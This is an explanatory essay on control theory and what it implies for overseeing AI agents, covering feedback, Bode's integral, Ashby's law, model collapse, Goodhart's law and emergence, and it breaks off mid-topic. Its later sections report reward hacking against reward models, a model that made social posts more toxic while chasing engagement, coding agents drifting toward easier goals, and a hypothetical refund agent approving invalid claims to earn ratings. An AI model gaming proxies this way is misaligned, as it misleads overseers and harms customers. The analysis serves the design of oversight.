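Feedback can make a system much more accurate than its parts. Suppose an amplifier multiplies a signal by A, which is 10,000 when the amplifier is new and 5,000 when it is old. An engineer takes 1% of the output and subtracts it from the input. The whole circuit then multiplies the signal by

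A/(1 + 0.01A)

This is 99.0 for the new amplifier and 98.0 for the old one, so the circuit loses only 1% of its gain when the amplifier loses half of its own.

In exchange, the engineer gives up most of the amplification. The circuit also needs an accurate measurement of its output. If the return path feeds back 2% of the output instead of 1%, the circuit multiplies the signal by only about 50, however good the amplifier is. Lund University's lecture slides *Feedback Fundamentals* (2020) add that feedback may cause instability and that it feeds measurement noise into the system. Similarly, if an airline uses inaccurate payment reports to correct its refund agent, it will make the agent's decisions fit those reports.

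### Bode's integral

Another cost comes from the fact that disturbances differ in speed. A gust shakes an aircraft within a fraction of a second, while burning fuel shifts its balance over hours. Let |S(ω)| be the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance with frequency ω, measured in radians per second (one cycle is about 6.3 radians). A factor of 0.1 means that feedback removes 90% of the effect, and a factor of 2 means that it doubles the effect. Bode's sensitivity integral, named after the engineer Hendrik Bode, states that

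∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = π × (p₁ + p₂ + …)

The numbers p₁, p₂ and so on are the growth rates of the system's unstable parts, in which an uncorrected deviation grows in proportion to e^(pt). If no part is unstable, the right side is zero.

The formula holds for a linear system, meaning one whose response to two disturbances together is the sum of its responses to each. The system must also have one measurement and one control signal, and its behaviour must not change over time. The controller must keep the system stable, and the loop's response must fall off fast enough at high frequencies.

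Because the total is fixed, a controller that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. If a controller in a stable system halves disturbances at frequencies up to 10 radians per second, it could keep the total unchanged by doubling those from 10 to 20, or by amplifying those from 10 to 30 by 41%.

Gunter Stein, an engineer at Honeywell, made this the subject of his 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*. In the printed version, Stein (2003) compares the designer, who can move amplification to other frequencies but never get rid of it, to a ditch digger moving dirt. In theory, the designer could spread the amplification thinly over endless high frequencies, but real hardware responds predictably only up to a certain frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth. Nearly all the amplification therefore has to fit below that frequency.

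This explains why a short stick is harder to balance on the hand than a long one. A stick of length L with its weight at the top has p = √(9.8/L), with L in metres. Stein puts a person's available bandwidth, Ω, at about 2 cycles, or 12.6 radians, per second. Spreading the amplification evenly over that bandwidth gives a factor of e^(πp/Ω), which is 2.2 for a one-metre stick, 4.2 for a 30-centimetre stick and 12 for a 10-centimetre stick. With a factor as large as 12, even slight imperfections in the person's movements make the stick fall.

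The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, had the same problem. At some speeds its p was 6 per second, so a deviation of the nose would double about every 0.12 seconds. According to Stein, flying it by hand would have been like balancing a stick one foot long. Its fuselage began to bend at about 40 radians per second, and its computers, which updated 80 times a second, were limited to a similar frequency.

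The designers wanted S to rise in proportion to frequency up to 3 radians per second and then stay at a constant level s up to 40. Bode's integral then requires

40 ln s − 3 = 6π

so s is about 1.73. Stein gives 1.75. No design method could lower this peak without changing the aircraft, the hardware or the performance target. Military rules required a phase margin of 45°, which means that the control loop must stay stable even if its response lags by an additional eighth of a cycle. Stein's realistic version of the design reached only 35°. Several teams failed to find an acceptable controller, and the X-29 flew under a special exemption.

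Bode's limit was therefore both proved and binding for the X-29. It reduced the safety margin but did not make flight impossible. Stein's rule of thumb for later aircraft is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times p, and the X-29's was less than seven times p.

### How much a delay costs

The cost of a delay is easiest to calculate for a process that moves in steps. Suppose a deviation x doubles at each step, a controller adds a correction u, and a random shock w with mean 0 and variance 1 arrives:

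xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ + uₜ + wₜ

The shocks are independent of each other, and the controller has a record of its past corrections. If it measures xₜ without delay, it sets uₜ = −2xₜ, which leaves only the newest shock. The variance of the deviation is therefore 1.

If the controller sees everything one step late, it can't yet correct for the previous shock, which has doubled in the meantime. The best it can do is to cancel everything older, which leaves 2wₜ₋₁ + wₜ. Doubling a shock multiplies its variance by 4, so the total variance is 4 + 1 = 5. With a delay of d steps, the smallest possible variance is

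1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4ᵈ

Three steps of delay give 85, so a typical deviation is about 9 times as large as with no delay. Ten steps give about 1.4 million.

The growth factor matters as much as the delay. If the deviation grows by 10% per step instead of doubling, three steps of delay leave a variance of only 5.4. If it halves at each step, the variance never exceeds 1.33, even without a controller.

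This calculation lets the controller make corrections of any size. Suppose instead that it can change x by at most 10 units per step. A deviation of 11 then doubles to 22, and the largest possible correction only brings it down to 12, so it keeps growing unless a shock happens to reduce it. Stein points out that every unstable system with limited controls has such a point of no return. His example is a Saab JAS 39 Gripen, an unstable fighter that crashed on landing in February 1989. According to press reports he cites, the controller had become unstable when the control surfaces reached their maximum speed.

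### How much information control needs

A controller also needs enough information. Suppose it knows only that x lies somewhere in an interval of length L. If x doubles at each step, so does the length of the interval. A message of R bits can then tell the controller which of 2ᴿ equal parts contains x. If shocks add at most 1 to the length, the new length is

2L/2ᴿ + 1

With one bit per step, this is L + 1, so the uncertainty grows forever. With two bits it is L/2 + 1, which settles at 2. To keep the uncertainty bounded, the channel must carry more than log₂ 2 = 1 bit per step on average.

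The data-rate theorem generalises this to any linear system. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the minimum data rate as the sum of the logarithms of all the unstable growth factors, so quantities that shrink on their own add nothing to it. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) expresses the same limit through the product of these factors. If one quantity doubles at each step and another grows by half, the product is 3 and the channel must carry more than log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits per step.

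The theorem concerns only whether deviations stay bounded, so a channel that barely meets the minimum may still allow very large ones. Sahai and Mitter's *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that for many channels that sometimes corrupt messages, the probability of a deviation larger than m can fall no faster than some fixed power of 1/m. Extreme deviations are then much more common than under a normal distribution, so a system that does well on average may still be unreliable.

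Keeping a nonlinear system near a point, keeping it in a region and bringing it back from anywhere are fundamentally different problems, according to the 2019 paper, and they need separate theorems. In a linear system, similar methods solve all three.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby was a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In the 1950s he asked how many different responses a regulator needs. Suppose the weather heats a room by 0 to 7 degrees above its target, in whole degrees, and a cooler can either stay off or lower the temperature by 4 degrees.

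| Heating by the weather | Result with cooler off | Result with cooler on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | off |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | off |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | off |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | off |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | on |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | on |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | on |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | on |

These choices leave four possible outcomes, from 0 to 3 degrees above the target. No other choices leave fewer, because with eight disturbances and two responses, the regulator must use one response for at least four disturbances. The outcomes in each results column all differ, so those disturbances lead to at least four outcomes.

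In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby measured variety as the logarithm of each of these numbers. Here the disturbances have 3 bits of variety and the responses have 1, so the outcomes have at least 2.

The law assumes that, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. If thick walls made pairs of disturbances have the same effect, there would be only four effective disturbances and at least two outcomes. *The Law of Requisite Variety* includes such buffering as a separate term K, which lowers the minimum variety of outcomes:

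V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) − K

The law also concerns only the number of different outcomes, not whether they are acceptable. If people are comfortable at anything up to 3 degrees above the target, two responses are enough for the cooler to do its job.

### Must a good regulator contain a model?

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, went further and claimed that anyone who wants to regulate a system has to build a model of it. In their theorem, the system is in some state s, a regulator chooses a response r, and s and r determine an outcome z. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how much they vary.

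The proof has two steps.

1. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state s in two ways that lead to different outcomes. By shifting some probability to the response that leads to the more common outcome, it could make the outcomes less varied. But then it was not optimal, so all its responses to s must lead to the same outcome.
2. Choosing one of these responses and dropping the others changes nothing about the outcomes. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has exactly one response to each state.

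Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model. They acknowledge that other optimal regulators may not be models, but describe them as "unnecessarily complex".

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem therefore does not show that every good regulator is a model. Its definition of a model is also very weak. A regulator that responds the same way to every state counts as a model, although it contains no information about the system. The theorem also defines "good" oddly, as a lack of variation, so a room that is always at 50°C counts as perfectly regulated.

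John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* notes that the theorem's proof assumes the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) finds the theorem's premises highly unlikely to hold in real settings. The idea that regulation requires an internal model is still popular. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts it, though it rejects the theorem as evidence that machines can be conscious.

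Wentworth repairs the theorem by asking what a regulator has to remember. Suppose an agent reads a passenger's file in the morning and writes a note. In the afternoon it learns which decision it has to make, and can use only the note and this new information. If the only possible task is to rebook passengers who are more than 50% likely to miss a connection, the agent can write the same note for a passenger whose chance is 60% as for one whose chance is 70%, but the notes have to differ if the threshold might turn out to be 65%.

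Wentworth proves that the note must contain exactly the probabilities that the file implies for the state of the system, in some encoding, under four conditions:

- The agent makes the best possible decisions.
- Information arrives in at least two stages, so the agent has to store some of it.
- The agent stores as little as possible.
- For any two different sets of probabilities, some later decision would have a different best answer.

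This is a model in the ordinary sense. But real systems rarely make perfect decisions or store only the minimum, so the theorem describes an ideal they may only approach.

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem with weaker conditions and a weaker conclusion. They call an agent a good regulator if the agent and its environment, once in some set of acceptable combined states, never leave it. An observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief about which environment states are possible, and these beliefs change consistently as new observations arrive. The beliefs may be trivial. In a mild climate, a heater that always runs at the same low power might keep a room between 19°C and 25°C. It has only one internal state, so an observer can attribute to it only the belief that the room is in that range.

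In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a stronger result by requiring more of the agent. They showed that if an agent keeps making good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The better its decisions, the more accurate the model must be.

In 2025 Richens, Everitt and two colleagues proved a similar result for agents that can achieve many multi-step goals. They also showed how to extract the model from the agent's behaviour. The agent is asked to choose between making an event happen at most k times in n attempts and making it happen more than k times. The k at which the agent switches goals gives a rough estimate of the event's probability. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment and that the environment's rules don't change. It doesn't apply to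 agents that pursue only immediate results.

None of these theorems limits reliability. Richens and Everitt's results could even help engineers find where an agent is likely to fail, by comparing the model extracted from it with reality.

### What this means for overseeing AI

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes cybernetics as the missing science of AI agents. It treats the text in an agent's context as the state of the system, the language model as the regulator, and the results of the agent's actions as feedback.

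Coding agents sometimes receive a failed test result and then repeat their old plan, which Wang and colleagues call feedback blindness. Based on their comparison, they recommend that other software run the tests after every edit and, if a test fails, reject further edits until the agent has written a diagnosis. They also suggest restating the original task to the agent every 20 to 50 steps, so that it doesn't drift towards easier goals, and requiring human approval for commands that destroy data.

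These suggestions are sensible, but they aren't derived quantitatively from the theorems. Wang and colleagues write the basic law of feedback as a gain multiplied by the difference between a target and a measurement. Both are angles for the X-29's nose, but for a coding agent the target is a task description and the measurement is an error message, and they don't define a difference between these that could be multiplied by a gain. They don't measure a growth factor or delay either. They rank feedback from code tests above feedback in research, which is sparse and late, but they don't give a data rate for either. Bode's integral and the data-rate theorem are so far only analogies for such agents.

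Wang and colleagues also require an agent to have at least as many distinguishable responses and internal states as its environment has states. The atmosphere has vastly more states than any pilot or autopilot, so none meets this condition, yet aircraft fly safely. The condition does not account for which differences between states matter for the goal.

The same omission weakens the argument that people cannot regulate AI systems more complex than themselves. Ashby's law is about the number of responses and outcomes, not the number of neurons or parameters. The program that caps refunds has only two responses, to allow a payment or block it, but it handles every message a customer could write. Blocking prevents payment whatever the message was, so the law's main assumption doesn't hold here.

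The law does apply when different errors need different corrections. A supervisor who can only approve or decline can stop every wrong payment, but she can't turn eight different wrong amounts into the right ones. The airline can solve this by letting her edit the amount. Using the law this way requires a list of the errors that matter and the corrections available. Someone can write that list for refunds, but nobody has one for a general-purpose agent.

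Contrary to a common argument, oversight can work even when it is slower than the process it oversees. The delay calculation implies failure only when deviations grow quickly and the overseer makes every correction herself. The X-29's pilot was too slow to keep its nose steady, so a computer did that while he decided where to fly. An AI system's overseer can likewise leave fast corrections to simple programs, provided somebody knows in advance which corrections are needed.

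Overseers can also stop the system, an option the X-29's pilot lacked because the aircraft needed its controller every second in flight. The airline can switch off its refund agent and let its staff take over, or slow the process down by holding each payment for a day before it goes to the bank. Neither measure helps once an action has done irreversible damage, such as deleting the only copy of a database, so such actions need approval beforehand.

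The airline could replace part of the analogy with measurements. Its logs show how long a mistake remains before someone corrects it. To estimate how fast errors grow, engineers could plant one wrong seat assignment in a simulated rebooking and compare the result with runs that lack it. If the planted error leads to an average of 1.5 wrong seats after ten steps, errors grow by about 4% per step, and a reviewer checking after twenty steps would find about two wrong seats for each original mistake. If it leads to 30 wrong seats after ten steps, the reviewer would find about 900, or every seat on the flights if there are fewer than that. An agent with the slower error growth may need only an occasional review, but one with the faster growth needs an automatic check after every step.

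## Learning from data and scores that the system itself affects

If the airline retrains its refund agent every month on the previous month's cases, a feedback loop runs through the training data. Customers copy messages that have won refunds, such as ones that mention a bereavement, and their cases then influence the next version of the agent.

Engineers can assess such a feedback loop by tracing how the system's output reaches its input, estimating how strong the effect is, and identifying what information comes from outside the loop. They can estimate the strength by changing the output in a few randomly chosen cases and measuring how the later data change. Outside information might be a death certificate, or a decision by an employee who hasn't seen the agent's answer.

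### Forecasts that change the outcome

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. One of their examples is a bank that charges borrowers more when it expects more of them to default. The higher payments then cause further defaults. Suppose that

default rate = 4% + 0.5 × forecast

If the bank forecasts a default rate of 4%, then 6% of the borrowers default. It retrains its model and forecasts 6%, and 7% default. The next forecasts are 7%, 7.5% and 7.75%, and they approach 8%, where forecast and outcome agree. A model at this point is performatively stable, meaning it is the best model for the data its use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. If each point of forecast added 1.2 points of defaults instead of 0.5, the forecasts would be 4%, 8.8%, 14.6% and 21.5%, and would keep climbing.

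Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. γ and β describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. The loss must curve upwards everywhere by at least γ, and β limits how fast its slope changes when the parameters or the data change. For a forecast judged by squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1. The bank's ε is 0.5.

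*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that retraining may never settle if any one of these conditions fails. For example, if a forecast of heavy traffic keeps every driver off a road and a forecast of light traffic attracts them all, the forecasts alternate forever. The loss of a large neural network does not curve upwards everywhere, so the theorem does not cover language models.

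Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using data on 18,357 people, who could adjust details such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score. When the lender updated its model by one small step per round, the model settled if people's adjustments were small. Every simulated case was outside the range covered by the paper's theorem for this method, so being outside that range doesn't mean the model will fail to settle.

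A stable forecast can also be a bad one. When the bank forecasts 8%, half of the defaults result from its own interest rates. If it forecast 0% and charged accordingly, only 4% of borrowers would default, and its mean squared error would fall from 0.074 to 0.040, even though that forecast would be too low. Retraining can't find this solution because each round only fits the forecast to defaults that occurred under the current rates. The bank could find it by offering some randomly chosen borrowers a lower rate. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and the best model are close together when the sensitivity is low enough.

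Including older data in retraining can stabilize a loop that overshoots. Suppose the airline publishes a forecast of calls to its helpline, and customers stay away when the forecast is high, so the number of calls is 220 − 1.2 × forecast. A forecast of 100 would be stable because it would produce 100 calls. Starting from 110, retraining on the latest day alone gives forecasts of 88, 114 and 83, and the swings keep growing. If the airline instead averages the last two days from the second retraining on, the forecasts are 88, 101, 106, 95 and 99, and eventually settle at 100. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that reusing data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge for a wider class of problems. Averaging two rounds would not have stabilized the bank's loop with the factor of 1.2, because its errors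 all push in the same direction.

### Models trained on their predecessors' output

Real repayments give the bank new information in every round. The loop is more dangerous when a model learns only from text or images that an earlier model generated. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages of "model collapse". The models first lose information about rare cases. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

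A Gaussian, or bell curve, shows how the variation disappears. Draw n values x₁ to xₙ from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². Fit a new Gaussian to them, using their average m as its mean and their average squared distance from m as its variance. Because m is computed from the same values, they lie closer to m than to μ:

Σ(xᵢ − μ)² = Σ(xᵢ − m)² + n(m − μ)²

The left side averages nσ². The last term averages σ², because the mean of n values has a variance of σ²/n. That leaves (n − 1)σ² for the middle term, and dividing by n gives an average new variance of

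σ² × (1 − 1/n)

Each generation therefore loses, on average, 1/n of its variance. With n = 100, an average of 37% of the original variance remains after 100 generations and 0.004% after 1,000.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this average loss, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero. Each generation now multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. Factors of 1.5 and 0.5 average 1, but together they leave 75% of the variance, so the variance shrinks in a typical run while a few runs with large variance keep the average up. According to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024), the number of generations the variance takes to shrink grows roughly in proportion to n. A typical run needs about 460 generations to lose nine tenths of its standard deviation when n = 100, and about 4.6 million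 when n = 1,000,000.

Rare cases disappear much sooner than common ones. If an unusual fare rule appears once in a large set of records, a new set of the same size, drawn at random from the old one, lacks it 37% of the time. Once the rule is lost, no later generation can recover it. A result by Suresh and colleagues implies that a word with 100 occurrences has a more than 99.99% chance of surviving ten generations.

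Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m. They trained it further on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new training set of the same size, trained the next generation on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original text at each generation, performance declined only slightly.

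### Keeping the original data

The Gaussian example and the harsher version of the OPT test both discard old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding each generation's output to everything collected before. They analysed linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If c is the first model's expected squared error, then after k generations the error is

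- c × k if new data replace the old
- c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²) if data accumulate

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, the squared error is 100 times its original size with replacement and 1.63 times with accumulation. Accumulation limits the error because the k-th generation supplies only 1/k of the accumulated data, so its noise adds 1/k² to the squared error.

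Their experiments with language models of 9 to 125 million parameters gave similar results. Replacing the old data increased the error, while adding to the data kept it level or reduced it. The larger training set was only part of the reason, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the old data with an equally large set of purely synthetic text. The "original" data were children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the tests show the value of keeping a fixed starting set, whether or not people wrote it.

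Accumulation protected image models less well. One model's error still rose slowly, and the faces it generated seemed to lose details such as glasses. A model's average error can stay bounded even as it loses rare cases, and those may be the requests for which an airline most needs a reliable agent.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw no collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most catastrophic forecasts unrealistically assume developers will throw away all their real data, but they consider the loss of rare cases a real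 threat.

### Evidence from models trained on synthetic text

Developers now generate training text deliberately. Researchers at Meta trained more than 1,000 language models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and models trained only on generated textbooks did notably worse in many subject areas.

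The source of synthetic text matters, as well as its share of the training data. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that synthetic text faithful to real documents helps a model learn more from those documents, and warns that unconstrained generation risks collapse.

*It's All Training* (2026), by researchers at the AI company Pleias and several universities, goes furthest. They trained models entirely on synthetic questions, answers and reasoning, mostly based on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. For comparison, they trained two otherwise identical 600-million-parameter models on ordinary text, one on Wikipedia and one on educational documents, and gave both extra training in answering questions. The synthetic-text model still led by 16 to 17 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 on open-ended ones. It lagged substantially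 behind other companies' models on tests of broad web knowledge, which its source articles didn't cover.

These results show that synthetic text does not always harm a model. They provide less evidence about long loops, because each study covers essentially one round, and the models that wrote the text had learned from human writing. Another limitation is that the Pleias team designed the data, the models and the comparison.

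*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* makes a stronger claim, that collapse persists as scale increases and is highly sensitive to even minimal fractions of synthetic data. A small fraction can do lasting harm. If 1% of an airline's refund records are always synthetic and average €50 too much, the estimated average refund stays €0.50 too high, however many records the airline collects. But this error doesn't grow from one generation to the next.

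Collapse is proved for loops that repeatedly replace their data with samples of the same size and add no new data, so it is not established that AI must degrade by training on its own output. Developers can avoid collapse by keeping the original data, adding new observations, or checking generated examples against something outside the model. For example, a program that passes a well-designed test carries information from the test, even if a model wrote the program. Preserving rare cases is harder, since few tests include them.

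### When a measure becomes a target

Scores can mislead a learning system even when its data are genuine. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Goodhart's law now usually refers to the effects of optimising a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes several mechanisms behind it, including regressional and causal ones.

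Regressional Goodhart occurs because the proxy contains error, and choosing the highest score also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose an airline tests many versions of its agent on 100 requests each. Their true success rates average 80%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and chance adds an error with the same standard deviation. If the true rates and the errors both follow a bell curve, a version that scores 90% has an expected true rate of 85%. With 2,500 requests per version, the expected true rate for the same score would be 89.6%. The airline is right to choose the top scorer in both cases, but should expect its true rate to be below its score.

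*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that in the causal form, the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. The airline may notice that customers are happiest after short chats and reward the agent for ending chats sooner. But if those chats were short because the problems were easy, cutting off a customer with a difficult problem won't make her happy. The airline would have to shorten some chats at random and see whether satisfaction rises, because a longer test wouldn't help.

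The harm from optimising a measure depends on how large its rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, optimisation does little harm. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, higher scores go with worse results among the top scores. This could happen if a few versions of an agent found a bug that gave them thousands of extra points.

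### Over-optimised rewards

Developers often train a language model to maximise the score from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao and colleagues measured how far such training can go before it does harm. They used one fixed reward model in place of human judges and trained the language model to maximise the score from another. As training moved the language model further from its starting point, its score from the fixed reward model rose and then fell.

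*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula for this curve as

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's outputs differ from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. R peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β). By this formula, a developer who trains to about 2.7 times the best distance loses the whole gain, whatever the constants are.

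The 2024 paper found that the formula also fits methods that learn directly from people's preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of the true reward. Longer answers are an obvious way to raise a score, but correcting for length did not remove the problem. These curves are an empirical pattern observed in artificial set-ups, and they don't prove that every proxy must eventually fail.

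They also don't let developers reliably predict when to stop training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study found no explicit law for how the result depends on the amount of preference data. Developers can instead check the model during training against judgments the reward model wasn't trained on, and stop when the model starts to do worse by those judgments.

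A system can also over-optimise while it is in use, without further training. Alexander Pan and colleagues showed this in 2024 with language models whose earlier outputs and results fed into their later input. In one experiment, a model revised social media posts to get more engagement, and the posts became more engaging but also more toxic. A developer who looked for this feedback loop only in the training data would have missed it.

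An airline's agent could develop a similar habit if it keeps notes on which replies earned five stars, since customers tend to like generous refunds. The refund cap would limit each payment but not stop the agent from approving invalid claims. To detect this, staff could check a random sample of cases against the fare rules without showing the agent the results. If the airline also used that sample to choose new versions of the agent, the sample would become another proxy, and the final check would need fresh cases.

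## Predicting the behaviour of a whole from its parts

Checking fresh cases reveals an agent's bad habit only after it has formed. The airline would rather predict the habit from what it knows about the agent's parts. Several writers argue that nobody can predict a complex system's behaviour this way, because that behaviour is emergent.

### Weak and strong emergence

Behaviour is weakly emergent if it follows from a system's parts and rules but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step. The philosopher Mark Bedau introduced this definition in 1997. Strongly emergent behaviour would not follow from the parts, so even someone with unlimited computing power could not derive it from them. Some philosophers think consciousness is strongly emergent.

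The behaviour of software, including a language model, cannot be strongly emergent, because a program's output follows from its code, its inputs and any random numbers it draws. An engineer who records all of these can reproduce what the program did.

The physicist Philip Anderson's essay *More Is Different* (1972) is a common source for claims about emergence. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that scientists can work out from those laws how large collections of particles behave. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell explain in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that "different" refers to the new variables that describe the larger system. For example, engineers predict the flow of water from its pressure and mass without tracking individual molecules.

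John Conway's Game of Life, from 1970, illustrates weak emergence. Each cell of a square grid is alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

In Conway's Game of Life, five live cells can form a glider, which regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. There is no rule for movement, but anyone who knows about gliders can predict that after 4,000 steps on an empty grid, it will be 1,000 cells further along. Another pattern of five cells, the R-pentomino, keeps changing unpredictably for 1,103 steps before it settles down. People found that number by running the pattern, and nobody knows another way to get it from the rules.

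### Physical questions that no algorithm answers

Gliders can carry signals, and larger patterns can serve as logic gates and memory, so people can build a computer inside the Game of Life. For any program, they can construct a pattern that dies out if the program stops and survives if it doesn't. An algorithm that could tell whether any given pattern will die out would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. This result requires an unlimited grid, just as the undecidability of the halting problem requires unlimited memory.

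Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved a similar result for idealised materials. The spectral gap is the difference between a material's lowest possible energy and the next lowest, and it determines much of the material's behaviour at low temperatures. They considered square lattices of particles in which each particle affects only its neighbours, and showed that no algorithm can take a description of these effects and always determine whether the lattice has a gap as its size grows without limit.

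The proof builds a Turing machine into the material.

1. Choose the forces between particles so that the state of lowest energy records a complete run of the machine.
2. Add a small energy cost if the machine halts. For a single run, this cost becomes negligible as the lattice grows.
3. Use a pattern of interlocking squares to fit many copies of the run into the lattice. If the machine halts, the number of squares large enough to show it halting grows with the lattice's area, so the total cost grows too.
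4. Combine this lattice with a second one that has no gap, in such a way that the result has a gap of at least 1 if the machine halts and no gap if it doesn't.

Some of these materials seem gapless at every size a physicist simulates, but a gap suddenly appears at a larger size. No algorithm can compute that size in general, so extrapolating from small samples must sometimes fail. This result rigorously supports the worry that a large system may differ from smaller ones without warning.

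But Cubitt and colleagues describe their models as highly artificial, and they did not know whether small changes would remove the effect. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) answer this question in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* for a later version of the theorem, which concerns chains of particles. That version uses special markers to divide the chain into segments and relies on an exact cancellation of energies. This leaves an energy benefit that shrinks extremely fast as the segments get longer.

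They add a penalty ε to each marker. However small ε is, it exceeds the benefit once the segments are long enough. Whether there is a gap then becomes decidable, because it is enough to check chains up to a certain length, which doesn't depend on the Turing machine's input. The two-dimensional version may be sturdier, and they know of no comparably simple change that would disrupt it.

The undecidability proofs therefore apply to certain families of infinite, exactly specified materials. A physicist can still, in principle, work out the behaviour of a particular finite sample, though the calculation may be too long to carry out.

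### Shortcuts through a complex process

A process is computationally irreducible if the fastest way to find its state after a million steps is to work through every step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram suggests that such processes are common in nature and explain why complex systems are so hard to predict. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) describes this as a conjecture.

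Wolfram studied rows of cells, each holding 0 or 1. A rule determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Some of them produce patterns that look random.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether a less detailed description would be easier to predict. Rule 146 produces seemingly random patterns. A cell becomes 1 if the cell and its two neighbours, read from left to right, are 111, 100 or 001, and becomes 0 otherwise. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into groups of three cells and recorded only whether each group was all 1s.

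This coarser description follows a simple rule. Three adjacent cells all become 1 if and only if they and the cells on either side were all 1 one step earlier. A group is therefore solid if and only if it and both neighbouring groups were solid three steps earlier. A block of ten solid groups loses two groups every three steps, so it is gone after 15 steps. This prediction takes one line, even though nobody knows a shortcut for the value of a single cell far in the future.

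Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarser descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules, but some of these descriptions are as complex as the original rules. They don't know whether rule 146 is irreducible. They regard only rule 110, which can carry out any computation, as proven irreducible. Their predictable description of rule 110 captures only a trivial fact, that the sequence 01010 never appears after the first step.

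This is nearly useless as a forecast, but safety engineers often want this kind of statement, such as the one the airline can prove about its refund cap. So even if Wolfram is right about a system, some of its properties may still be easy to prove. Nobody has shown that these always include the properties people care about.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Language model developers face a related problem when they want to predict a larger model's behaviour from that of smaller ones. Some of this is easy, because a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as training grows, along curves that have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

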